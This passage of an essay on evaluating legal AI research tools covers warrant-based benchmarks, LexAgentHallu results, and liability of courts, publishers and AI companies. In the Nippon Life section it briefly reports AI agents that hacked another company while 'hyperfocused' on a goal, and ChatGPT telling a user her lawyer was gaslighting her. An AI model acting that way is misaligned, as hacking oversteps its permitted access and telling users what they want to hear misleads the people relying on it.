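Suppose the annotators decide that the Veterans Affairs question called for answering, narrowing and warning. A tool that only answered would have a precision of 1, a recall of one third, and an F1 score of 0.5. That score seems too high for an answer that gives a wrong deadline, so the scheme adds vetoes. An answer to a high-risk question scores zero if it presents an unsupported deadline, eligibility rule or similar claim as settled law. A total refusal gets limited credit if the tool could have given a narrower, supported answer.

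Errors also count for more when they could do more harm. Let *C* be the set of consequential claims in an answer, *F* the ones that lack support, go too far or rely on law that does not apply, and *w*(*c*) the weight of a claim. The error rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{c \in F} w(c)}{\sum_{c \in C} w(c)}$$

Taranukhin and Shwartz let the people who build each benchmark choose the weights. If an answer made three correct low-risk claims, each with a weight of 1, and got one deadline wrong with a weight of 5, its error rate would be 62.5%, compared with 25% if all claims counted equally. The builders must publish the weights before testing, because they could otherwise choose weights that favoured a particular tool.

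### The pilot

Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels on six questions. Two were about appeal deadlines, one against the federal agency and one against a private company. The others concerned Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent from the same-sex marriage decision, the *Casey* test, a bankruptcy deadline, and the landlord who would not repair the heat. They wrote three answers to each question by hand: a confident default answer, a broad refusal, and a carefully limited answer. From these 18 answers, they extracted 42 pairs of a claim and an authority.

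The pilot shows that people can apply the labels, but not how often real tools fail, since no AI system wrote any of the answers.

Their published labels for the 18 answers give these counts:

| Type of answer | Existence and topic | Full warrant | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Carefully limited | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

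The refusals show why the response needs a separate score. Their few general statements were all supported by law in force, yet none of them helped the user. The only default answer that passed was about the private company, to which the ordinary 30-day rule applied.

The pilot is weaker evidence that checking for warrant finds errors other checks miss. All 18 answers passed the existence and topic checks, partly because an answer that cited nothing could pass. The five answers that failed on warrant were also the five that had failed, or only partly passed, the check on whether a source supports the sentence, so a strict support check would have flagged the same five. But people who knew the governing law assigned those support labels, and software that saw only the cited passage might have passed some of the five answers.

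Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a follow-up with 20 to 50 questions, answers from several public systems, and at least two annotators for each answer. They accept that their case would be weaker if warrant scores rarely changed the outcome of an evaluation.

### Errors of authority in LexAgentHallu

A larger benchmark of Chinese law supplies results from working systems. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, tested 18 legal agents, which are systems that work through a problem in several steps and call tools such as a statute search. The benchmark has 3,414 questions and sorts errors into 27 types, four of which concern authority:

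- Source fabrication, such as citing Article 1300 of a civil code that has 1,260 articles.
- Misapplication, where the source is real but does not apply or the agent misdescribes it. One example cites an article on a couple's joint property as the rule on their joint debts.
- Hierarchy error, such as using a local regulation to override a national statute.
- Granularity error, where the article is right but the paragraph is wrong.

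These cover much of the same ground as existence, attribution, authority status and jurisdiction. The Veterans Affairs answer would count as misapplication, and probably also as two errors listed elsewhere in the scheme, a wrong time limit and an omitted exception. The scheme has no separate category for outdated law. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other legal systems may need additional categories, such as one for confusing binding with persuasive precedent.

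The categories also do not cover errors in the source itself. One covers agents that misread what a tool returned, but its definition assumes that the tool returned correct content. If an agent read opinion B accurately and repeated its mistake, the evaluator could mark the answer wrong but would have to blame the agent for misapplying an authority.

The best agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89% of its attempts. This rate does not apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept only those multiple-choice and similar questions that six other models had failed on all four tries.

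The more useful finding for the warrant view is that when agents answered an objective question correctly, 68% of their attempts on average still contained a legal error in the reasoning. Scoring only the final answer would miss these errors. But the figure is sensitive to mistakes by the language model that judged the attempts, because an attempt counts as faulty if the judge finds any one of up to 19 types of legal error. A judge with an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of 19 types would find an error in about 62% of flawless attempts. Zhou and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human experts on 86.9% of decisions, but not how many of its mistakes were false alarms.

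### The four kinds of source error

The warrant framework deals with some source errors much better than others.

| Source error | Would the five conditions catch it? | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| A judge misreports another case | Only if the annotator treats the earlier case as the authority | Open the earlier case |
| The law has changed since | Yes, under the currency condition | Check the rule as well as the opinion that states it |
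| The publisher's summary or flag is mistaken | A summary, yes; a flag, often not | Read the opinion and compare citators |
| The court misread the law, and its decision binds | No, because the answer has warrant in that region | Report the conflict and who can resolve it |

Changed law is the easiest of these. The pilot's question about *Casey* tests for it, and an answer fails if it presents the old test as current. But the annotator must check whether the rule is still in force, not only whether the cited case has been overturned. Lexis+ AI cited *Reynolds* for the same test, and no court had overturned *Reynolds* itself. The annotator also needs reliable records of how later courts treated a case, and in the sample that LLRX describes, citators disagree about this more often than not.

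A single date for the whole answer may not be enough either, as in the Japanese medical lawsuits where negligence and causation depend on different dates. The relation can cover such cases if annotators record a separate context for each claim.

A tool that presents a headnote as a court's holding fails this test because a headnote does not have the status of law. If the tool takes its wording from the headnote but cites the opinion, the annotator has to read the opinion to see that it does not support the claim. A mistaken citator flag is harder to detect, because the annotator may be relying on the same flag to decide whether a case is current.

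Opinion B is the difficult case because its false claim about case A meets all five conditions if the annotator accepts B as the authority for that claim.

The instructions for annotators allow a way around this problem. Annotators link each claim to the authority it offers "or implicitly relies on", and a claim about what happened in case A implicitly relies on case A. The instructions would be better with a clear rule that only a court's own decision or record can be the authority for what that court decided. The annotator would then have to open case A, and would label the claim a contradiction.

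A benchmark may catch the error without this rule, because each question comes with a list of acceptable authorities. If the person who wrote the list had found case A, the annotator could see that binding law contradicts the tool's advice. A tool answering a new question has no such list. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose tests in which the retrieved documents omit a controlling exception. However, none of the seven kinds of test they list uses an otherwise valid source with a false statement added to it.

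### Who decides that a court is wrong?

The hardest objection to this view is that courts help determine what the law is. If a court of appeals misreads a statute, an annotator who marks its decision as wrong puts their own reading above the court's. Even a lower-court judge may not do that. FindLaw quotes *Hutto v. Davis* (1982), in which the Supreme Court wrote that lower federal courts must follow its precedents "no matter how misguided" their judges think them.

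The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of authority, and the distinction narrows the objection. A decision has theoretical authority if there is good reason to believe it is correct, much as a patient has good reason to believe a doctor. It has practical authority if it helps to make the law. French courts officially treat earlier decisions as applications of the law, not sources of it, although lawyers regularly cite them. In common-law countries, a precedent has practical authority, so even a mistaken one can be binding.

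The judge in opinion B was reporting what another court had done in case A. The report is good evidence, because judges usually read the cases they describe, but reporting a granted motion as denied does not change the outcome of that motion. Anyone who reads case A can correct the error without claiming authority over the court. The objection therefore applies to mistaken rulings but has little force when a case is misreported.

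An appeals court's opinion can base a binding rule on a false description of case A. An annotator who assesses the rule and the description separately can find support for the rule but not for the description.

*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, compares a judge to the scorer in a game. The scorer's decision counts even when it is mistaken, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule, and people can use that rule to criticise the decision. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper on argument in court decisions, explains this by separating two things that judges do. They declare an outcome, which gives it legal force until someone with the power to change it does so. They also assert that the law supports the outcome, and that assertion may be false.

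In *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, Kristan objects that this account leads to a contradiction, because it implies that it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. Kristan tests three solutions and concludes that none supports Hart's distinction. The problem seems less serious for a research tool, which can specify the court each claim is about. "A district judge must apply this rule" and "the Supreme Court could reject this rule" are compatible, and both can have warrant.

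There is also a practical reason for a tool to report a mistaken rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that fairness alone does not justify repeating errors, because one person's unfair loss is no reason to impose the same loss on someone else. Predictability is a better reason, because people can plan around a rule that courts will apply. Someone who asks a research tool about the law usually wants to know what a court will do, which a theoretically better reading of the statute would not tell them.

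### A mistaken precedent in force

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989) shows why an answer may need more than the rule. Investors who had put about $400,000 into securities sued their broker after the investments went bad. They had signed an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration, a private process outside the courts. In *Wilko v. Swan* (1953), the Supreme Court had held such agreements void for claims under the Securities Act of 1933.

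The court of appeals enforced the agreement anyway, because it thought later Supreme Court decisions had made *Wilko* obsolete. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that *Wilko* was "incorrectly decided" and overruled it, but said the court of appeals should have followed *Wilko* and left the overruling to the Supreme Court. The dissenting justices called the lower court's refusal to follow *Wilko* "an indefensible brand of judicial activism" and listed seven district court decisions that had departed from it in the same way.

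The day before that decision, a tool would have been right to report *Wilko* as a controlling precedent and wrong to report it as overruled, even though the second answer would have predicted the result. Yet the U.S. Supreme Court applied its new rule to these investors, as it usually does with new rules, so an earlier answer that mentioned only *Wilko* would not have warned them that they could lose.

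A good answer in early 1989 would have stated that *Wilko* made such agreements void. It would also have reported that the Supreme Court had enforced an arbitration agreement under a nearly identical provision in 1987, and that some lower courts had stopped following *Wilko*. Finally, it would have explained that only the Supreme Court could overrule the decision and only Congress could amend the statute. The tool could give this answer without deciding whether *Wilko* was right.

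The answer should also mention that a lawyer facing a bad precedent can ask the court to distinguish it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a lower court may distinguish a precedent, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a relevant way. The difference has to be a real reason for another result, because the court must still treat the precedent as correctly decided.

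Taranukhin and Shwartz also allow lawyers to attack a precedent directly. A good-faith argument for changing the law can have warrant even if a court rejects it. An answer making such an argument must state current law accurately, present the proposed change as an argument, and disclose the authority against it. This is close to what Rule 11 allows a lawyer to sign.

### Criticised law and unsettled law

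The "unsettled" label, another of their replies to the objection, gives a tool credit for reporting a conflict between authorities. But it does not fit every disputed precedent. *Wilko* was controversial in early 1989 but still binding. A tool that called every criticised rule unsettled would make binding law look optional.

*Disfavored Precedent as a Challenge for the Lower Federal Courts* (Bradley and Grove, 2026) examines how appeals courts treat precedents that the Supreme Court has weakened without overruling. One was *Chevron*, on deference to government agencies. The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016 but did not overrule it until 2024. In between, a federal appeals court wrote that the doctrine "is open to question, but it is the law," and a research tool could describe a weakened precedent in almost the same words.

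In other cases the label fits. For decades, courts commonly used the *Lemon* test, from a 1971 case, to decide whether a government had favoured religion. After the justices split over it in 2019, several appeals courts added up the votes in the separate opinions and concluded that the test no longer applied, at least to public displays. Other judges objected that only a majority of the justices could discard it. The Supreme Court rejected the test in 2022. Between those rulings, an answer that reported the disagreement would have been more accurate than a confident yes or no about whether the test still applied.

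The right label can also depend on the region. *Bivens*, another 1971 decision, let people sue federal officials for damages over some constitutional violations. The Supreme Court has not overruled it but has rejected every such claim it has considered since 1980. New claims now usually fail if they differ meaningfully from the few the Court once allowed. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit suggested that the difference between a home and a parking lot was enough, while in 2023 the Seventh Circuit called the difference between a home and a hotel trivial. The answer "you can sue under *Bivens*" has only partial support anywhere, and how misleading it is depends on where the user lives.

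Almost every important precedent has critics, so a tool also has to decide which criticism to report. Bradley and Grove argue that lower courts should consider criticism or narrowing of a precedent only when it appears in the Supreme Court's binding decisions, and should ignore separate opinions, the Court's silence about a precedent, and changes in related areas of law. This test is sensible for stating the current rule but too strict for warnings, because a lawyer preparing a *Chevron* argument in 2023 would have wanted to know that the Supreme Court had not relied on the doctrine for years.

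### Cost and disagreement

Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 expert hours, plus setup time. It would contain 1,500 to 3,000 claim-authority pairs, so experts would have about five minutes to check each one. That may be enough for a federal deadline, where the exception is in the paragraph after it. It seems too short for case law, since experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues took more than an hour per question to check retrieved Canadian decisions.

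The cost would also recur, because annotators have to extract and check claims again for every new system. A language model can suggest labels, but Taranukhin and Shwartz want experts to confirm the labels on high-risk claims. To save money, they would start with narrow subjects and reuse records of how authorities relate to one another.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues report 170 to 250 hours of work by two experts, or three to four minutes per question. Many of their questions already had answers, and a language model drafted the marking checklists. Neither estimate includes a separate step for reading the earlier cases that a cited opinion describes, which would expose opinion B.

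Experts will also disagree. Three qualified Chinese lawyers agreed on 91% of the checklist items they reviewed in *LexAgentHallu* and on 95% of the judge's decisions. Agreement may well be lower for common-law questions, where careful lawyers can describe the same holding differently. Taranukhin and Shwartz expect annotators to agree more about whether a source exists than about its later treatment or whether it indirectly supports a claim. They therefore want benchmarks to report agreement separately for each condition and to preserve disagreement about unsettled law instead of forcing a single answer.

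That last policy needs a limit. Opinion B and case A are both genuine sources that conflict about what happened in case A. An annotator who applied the "valid sources conflict" rule literally would label the outcome unsettled and excuse the tool, even though reading the decision in case A would settle it.

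## The view that courts, publishers and AI companies share responsibility

An annotator or careful lawyer who opens case A corrects only one answer. Opinion B still contains the error, and the tool keeps quoting it to other users. The fourth view therefore assigns responsibility to the parties who can deal with the error for everyone: the court that issued the opinion, the publisher that distributes it, and the AI company whose tool retrieves it.

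On this view, responsibility should follow control. Suppose 300 people ask the tenant's question in a year, and each needs 20 minutes to check the answer against case A. If they all check, they spend 100 hours doing what one corrected sentence would have done. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a general version of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he proposed that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

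A single user is also poorly placed to notice the error. The publisher holds both opinions, and the AI company decides which passages its tool retrieves, whether the tool follows citations back to earlier cases, and how confidently it words the answer. Making these companies responsible would give them a financial reason to prevent errors that now cost them very little, and it wouldn't excuse the lawyer who signs. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026) lists Thomson Reuters as the alleged developer of the tool in *Farris*, but the court penalised only the lawyer.

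### Courts and judges

Courts have the most direct control over opinion B. A duty based on control would require more than the withdrawals in New Jersey and Mississippi. The court would have to identify the false statement, keep the original available under a clear notice, and send the correction to the publishers. The correction to opinion B would take about a paragraph.

Nobody can enforce such a duty by suing the judge, because American judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts unless they act with no jurisdiction at all. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilize her 15-year-old daughter without holding a hearing or appointing anyone to represent the girl, who thought she was having her appendix out. The Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue the judge. Writing an opinion is plainly a judicial act, so the tenant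 would have no claim against the judge who wrote opinion B. Courts generally extend the same protection to law clerks who help with decisions.

The usual defence of immunity is that judges should not have to decide cases in fear of being sued by the loser, who can appeal instead. That defence works less well here because the tenant was not a party to the case that produced opinion B and has no right to appeal it.

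Courts can still regulate their own use of AI, and some have begun to. Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, which took effect in September 2025, requires every state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct anything false. The rule covers judges only when they use AI for tasks other than deciding cases. A companion standard recommends the same checks when they use it to decide cases, but is not binding.

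The federal courts have relied on guidance rather than rules for AI use. The Administrative Office told Senator Grassley in October 2025 that it had sent the courts interim guidance that July. The guidance allows judges and staff to use AI, but cautions against delegating decisions in cases to it and recommends that users independently verify its output. It also encourages each court to write its own policy.

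Both sets of rules cover only AI output, so a judge who misremembers case A without using AI breaks neither, even though the error misleads readers just as badly. Judge Wingate's promise to attach a printout of every cited case applies to all drafts, so it addresses this problem better, provided someone reads the printouts.

According to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (December 2026), a federal judge in Illinois restricted the use of AI in hearings after a lawyer used a chatbot to answer her questions in court. She also addressed a message to AI agents, asking them to warn their users. Whether a chatbot passes on the warning depends on the company that built it.

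### Publishers and their terms

Publishers control what appears alongside a judge's words. On this view, Westlaw and Lexis would add a warning when someone shows them that an opinion misdescribes a real case, as they already do for invented cases. Their AI tools would have to show the warning too.

Legal publishers' contracts put most of the risk on the customer. The standard terms for Westlaw and Lexis do not guarantee that the material is free of errors, and they limit what a customer can recover if it isn't. Thomson Reuters's general terms also make customers responsible for reviewing its services' output and for any decision they base on it. A lawyer's client, who suffers if the answer is wrong, has usually never seen these terms.

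Free services use similar language. The legal website Justia warns that its annotations may not reflect current law, that AI helped write some of its summaries, and that people should read the full case before relying on one. For example, its page for *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), a lawsuit over a mushroom guide, gives as the "Primary Holding" that misrepresentations in a book may make the author liable but not the publisher. The appeal concerned only the publisher, and the judges decided nothing about authors. A tool that retrieved the summary instead of the opinion would repeat the error.

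*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) argues that a disclaimer should not by itself settle whether a vendor is liable. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted for sales of goods, a seller who makes a factual promise about a product gives an express warranty, and a general disclaimer elsewhere in the contract cannot cancel it. LexisNexis, for example, has advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. A customer who sued over such a promise would first have to persuade a court that a database subscription counts as goods. Even then, a citation to Opinion B wouldn't break the promise, because the link leads to a real opinion that contains the quoted words.

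Their larger proposal is strict liability, which makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product however careful the seller was. They would treat a legal research tool as defective if its maker chose a design that can fabricate when a feasible alternative would not. A lawyer's failure to check would reduce the damages but not end the company's liability. They predict a verdict on facts like those in *Farris* within five years.

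This would help clients whose lawyers filed invented quotations, but it would do much less for the tenant. A tool that could only copy passages from its database would never fabricate anything, but it would still copy the false sentence from opinion B. Source errors would be covered only if the defect were something else, such as a tool's failure to open case A before answering a question that depends on it.

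### A chart maker that copied a government error

A court has held an aviation chart publisher liable for reproducing someone else's mistake. In 1973 a World Airways cargo plane crashed near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing all six people on board. The pilot was using a chart from Jeppesen, which turned the government's written landing procedures into charts. The airline and relatives of the dead sued Jeppesen and the government in *Brocklesby v. United States*, and Beezer (1985) wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion. The jury considered breach of warranty, negligence and strict liability (*Spatial Products*, 2008).

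Jeppesen argued that its chart showed the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure correctly, so the FAA was responsible for any defect. An AI company could make almost the same argument about opinion B. The Ninth Circuit rejected Jeppesen's argument and upheld the verdict against it. The court reasoned that Jeppesen had converted the government's text into a picture and sold the result to pilots as a complete guide, which went beyond reprinting the text. Jeppesen was therefore strictly liable for the chart, even though the defect came from the government.

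A company that cannot change an official procedure can still look for mistakes in it. The aviation magazine Flying describes an error that stayed in the government's landing chart for Leesburg for four publication cycles. Jeppesen's version never contained the error, probably because the company ran each procedure through software that looked for inconsistencies. A legal publisher could similarly compare an opinion's description of another case with the case itself.

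The government also shares the cost in aviation. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *§ 15.101 Applicability*, a publisher that incurs liability because its chart accurately showed a defective FAA procedure can seek indemnification. An injured person can therefore sue the publisher, which can pass the cost back to the FAA. There seems to be no equivalent for court opinions. A legislature could create one without changing judicial immunity, because the public treasury would pay instead of the judge.

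### A mushroom guide

The court in *Winter* reached the opposite result. Two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms in 1988 after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They alleged that the book gave misleading information about the most deadly species. The publisher, Putnam, had bought finished copies from a British company and had not written or edited the text.

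The Ninth Circuit, which had also decided *Brocklesby*, ruled for Putnam. Sneed reasoned that a book may be a product as a physical object, but the ideas in it are not. He worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The plaintiffs offered to limit the rule to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but he thought no court could draw that line clearly.

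They also pointed to the aviation cases. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. He added that computer software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might, like a chart, count as a product. That remark is the most useful in the opinion for someone suing an AI company, but it is dicta because the case involved only a book. Sneed also wrote it long before software could draft an essay.

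The negligence claim failed too. Publishers have no general duty to investigate the accuracy of what they publish, and the court refused to reintroduce that duty by requiring a warning label. A publisher may take on the duty voluntarily, though. Sneed cited an earlier California case in which *Good Housekeeping* could be held liable for a product it had examined and given its seal. A citator symbol is somewhat similar, because editors examine later cases before they assign it. But a positive symbol on opinion B would certify only how later courts had treated B, not whether B described case A accurately.

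### Which one is an AI answer more like?

| | *Brocklesby* | *Winter* | AI answer based on opinion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error began | Government procedure | Authors' text | Judge's description of case A |
| What the defendant did with it | Turned text into a chart | Sold finished copies | Selected a passage and wrote an answer from it |
| How people use the result | As a guide during a landing | As a reference to read and apply | As a starting point for research, or as the only advice |
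| Harm | Deaths and a destroyed plane | Severe illness | Usually a lost case or money |
| Outcome | Liable | Not liable | No decision yet |

The answer in the tenant's case seems closer to the chart. The company converts official material into another form and sells the result to people who want to act on it without consulting the original, whereas Putnam did none of the converting. The answer is also specific: a user can read "The court in case A denied the motion" and apply it directly, as a pilot does with an altitude on a chart.

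Other answers look more like the book. A tool that sets out the arguments for abandoning a precedent is offering ideas, and strict liability for those would raise all of Sneed's worries. A single reply can contain both kinds of answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas or expression within it. It is hard to say how that distinction would apply to a tool that routinely relies on one court's account of another, because this reliance is a design choice but affects only the words the tool produces.

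Even if a court accepted the comparison with the chart, the tenant might recover nothing. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, a reader of auto repair books claimed only financial losses, and the court held that California does not allow strict liability for such losses. Most wrong legal answers cause people to lose money or a lawsuit. The court also followed *Winter* and refused to make the defendants investigate their books' accuracy. Sneed had cited a decision that denied recovery to investors who relied on an inaccurate financial publication, and the tenant is more like them than like an injured mushroom picker.

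Negligence may offer a narrower basis for liability. Nothing in *Winter* suggests that Putnam knew about the errors before anyone fell ill, so the case does not settle what a publisher owes after someone reports an error. If the landlord's lawyer had sent the AI company copies of both opinions, and the tool had given the same answer six months later, the company could hardly argue that the tenant was asking it to investigate everything.

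### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's legal help

In the best-known lawsuit over an AI company's legal advice, the plaintiff is the user's opponent, Nippon Life. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim with Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not. Nippon Life (2026) alleges in its complaint, filed in Chicago on March 4, that she uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

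The judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that she simply had second thoughts about a valid settlement. According to the complaint, ChatGPT drafted dozens more papers for her in that lawsuit and another one. One of them cited *Carr v. Gateway*, which Nippon's lawyers could not find at the given citation, although ChatGPT gave them a summary of the case when they asked about it.

Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, aided an abuse of the court process and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

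OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. In a filing quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), the company argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill. It said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool, and that the judge in her own cases was responsible for dealing with bad arguments. OpenAI added that its users agree not to substitute the output for professional advice.

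The case was still pending on October 9, when Kalish (2026) described it in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a way to widen access to justice while also describing it as a program that predicts words. These positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a book of legal forms also helps people without knowing anything. Nippon's stronger reply is that the defendant is OpenAI, whose staff decided how to train the model and what to sell. Nippon has also cited OpenAI's account of an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal, which is in tension with its argument that the technology is incapable of intent.

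The licensing claim has a technical problem because Nippon did not sue under the statute Kalish considers the obvious fit, a 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from practising law. Another old Illinois statute bars unlicensed persons from doing so. On the substance, Illinois courts define legal practice broadly enough to include preparing court papers and giving clients any legal advice.

Licensing law is poorly suited to dealing with wrong answers because it applies whether or not an answer is correct. If the tool had found case A and correctly told the tenant that the claim would fail, that would also have been unlicensed advice. A company that lost such a suit would have a strong reason to stop answering legal questions but little reason to check its sources.

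Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the Nippon case as a problem of product design rather than hallucination. This framing may help a plaintiff get around section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* expects Nippon to attack the design of the service rather than the content on it, as the plaintiffs who won verdicts against Meta in March 2026 did.

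Under Section 230, an AI company's claim to immunity looks weakest for sentences its model composed and strongest for passages its tool copied from someone else. Opinion B's sentence was copied, so, oddly, the company might be best protected when it repeats a false source exactly. The tenant could answer that the company composed the word "yes" at the top and chose to present one judge's remark as the solution to a legal problem.

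The plaintiff in a second lawsuit is the user. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes *Craddock v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco on July 7. The owner of a bridal design business paid for ChatGPT and sent manufacturers the confidentiality agreements it had drafted. She alleges that the agreements were incomplete and left her designs unprotected. She also asked the chatbot to sign a contract promising to tell the truth, and it produced what it called a binding electronic signature. She is suing for breach of that contract, misrepresentation and failure to warn.

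The breach of contract claim looks far-fetched, but the claims about warnings and advertising fit well with the view that responsibility is shared, because OpenAI controls both. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that the core question in such cases is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. She expects courts to ask whether a general warning that AI makes mistakes was enough, and how a fix would have affected the product.

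Neither lawsuit involves a real source that misstates the law, so a win for either plaintiff would leave the tenant's position uncertain. Courts may well develop the rules in medical cases first. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication. The limit on financial losses that defeated the claim by the reader of the repair books does not apply to a death.

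### People without lawyers

Many people go to court with no lawyer to sign for them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) collects the American figures. At least one side had no lawyer in 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019, and in about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases that state courts receive each year. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants appeared without a lawyer.

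Self-represented litigants sign their own filings, and Rule 11 applies to their signatures too, but in practice judges make allowances. Federal courts have read their complaints generously since the Supreme Court told them to in *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), and judges deciding on sanctions can consider what the person could reasonably have known. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 cases in a year in which New York state judges dealt with false citations and similar material. Six involved people without lawyers, and judges did not impose large fines on them.

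If the tenant sues relying on opinion B, the judge may be lenient about sanctions for the mistake but will still follow case A. The tenant will have lost the filing fee, the time, and perhaps the chance to make a better argument.

One of the New York litigants told the court that, without a lawyer, he had no access to specialised legal databases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson discuss this problem in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. Many American opinions are available only behind the paywalls of Westlaw or Lexis, and some are missing even there. Free projects such as CourtListener have made progress but are incomplete. Liu and colleagues want courts to provide free access to all opinions in an official format.

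They compare the United States with Canada, where the nonprofit database CanLII offers most court opinions free of charge. A Canadian judge can reasonably expect someone without a lawyer to check that a case exists, but it is harder to demand this of an American who would have to buy a subscription. However, CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents, so free checking software cannot use it.

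Missing data also limits software in the United States. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an AI agent caught only 18.2% of citations that pointed to the wrong page of the right case. They say this is because free databases often leave out the official page numbers.

They would also give courts and AI companies more to do. Courts could screen incoming filings for false citations and add a warning about AI to their guides for people without lawyers. (New Jersey's guide from December 2024 does not mention AI.) Companies could build citation checks into their free products, or have weak models decline legal questions or pass them to a stronger model. The free products matter because people who can't pay for a lawyer are likely to use them. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The rate of false citations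 fell substantially with early versions of GPT-4o, but rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since replaced those models, so the rate today may be different.

Open data would help the tenant by making case A free to read. It would also make opinion B free to read, but without an editor's notes or a commercial citator. Someone still has to suggest that the tenant read case A, and the AI company that provides the answer is in the best position to do that.

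Lou and Shin give another reason to put duties on AI companies. Legal benchmarks use questions that experts have tidied up, while people without lawyers bury the important facts, leave some out, and start from mistaken ideas about the law. In one study they cite, when users left out necessary information, models silently filled the gap with assumptions and answered 41.1% of the time. A company therefore can't infer from a high benchmark score that its product is safe for a tenant. The company could find out by testing it on real tenants' questions, which no user is able to do.

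### Objections

Sharing responsibility can leave nobody clearly at fault, as the litigation over flight charts shows. In *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*, the company sought indemnification for a judgment, arguing that the jury had blamed the FAA's design of the landing procedure. The government denied that the jury had found this and pointed out that Jeppesen had left altitude restrictions off its chart. An appeals court had already sent the dispute back in 1989 so that another court could decide what share, if any, the government owed. A tenant with a few thousand dollars at stake could not afford to litigate such a dispute.

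But if responsibility isn't shared, it may fall on no one. In *The practice nobody licensed*, Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at a California appeals court, fears that lawyers would be abolishing their own profession if no one turned out to be responsible for AI's legal work. Blurred responsibility is also easier to avoid if each party has a separate duty that an outsider can check. The court would publish a correction, the publisher would attach it to the opinion, and the AI company would then stop its tool from giving the old answer. Each of these steps would have a date, so a judge could tell who failed without assigning percentages of blame for the original mistake.

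The objection about cost is stronger. Publishers that had to guarantee every sentence in millions of opinions would raise their prices, and Westlaw is already too expensive for most people without lawyers. AI companies might refuse to answer legal questions. According to Nippon's complaint, OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. New York legislators have considered going further with a bill that would ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue. Such rules protect people from bad advice partly by leaving them without advice, and the tenant would feel that loss far more than a wealthy litigant would.

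How much this matters depends on the kind of liability. Strict liability for every source error would probably do more harm than good, for much the same reasons Sneed gave about books. A duty to act on credible reports of errors would be far less burdensome, since the publisher or AI company would have to examine only the passages that someone had questioned. But it would come too late for the first person misled by opinion B, who would often be the one who discovered the problem.

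Vendors of legal research tools also argue that their customers are professionals who know they have to verify the output. Similarly, under product liability law, the manufacturer of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor. Austin Litle and colleagues respond that the vendor's defence should fail if its marketing led lawyers to underestimate the risk. A vendor that advertises the hours its product saves can't assume that every customer will spend those hours reading the cited cases.

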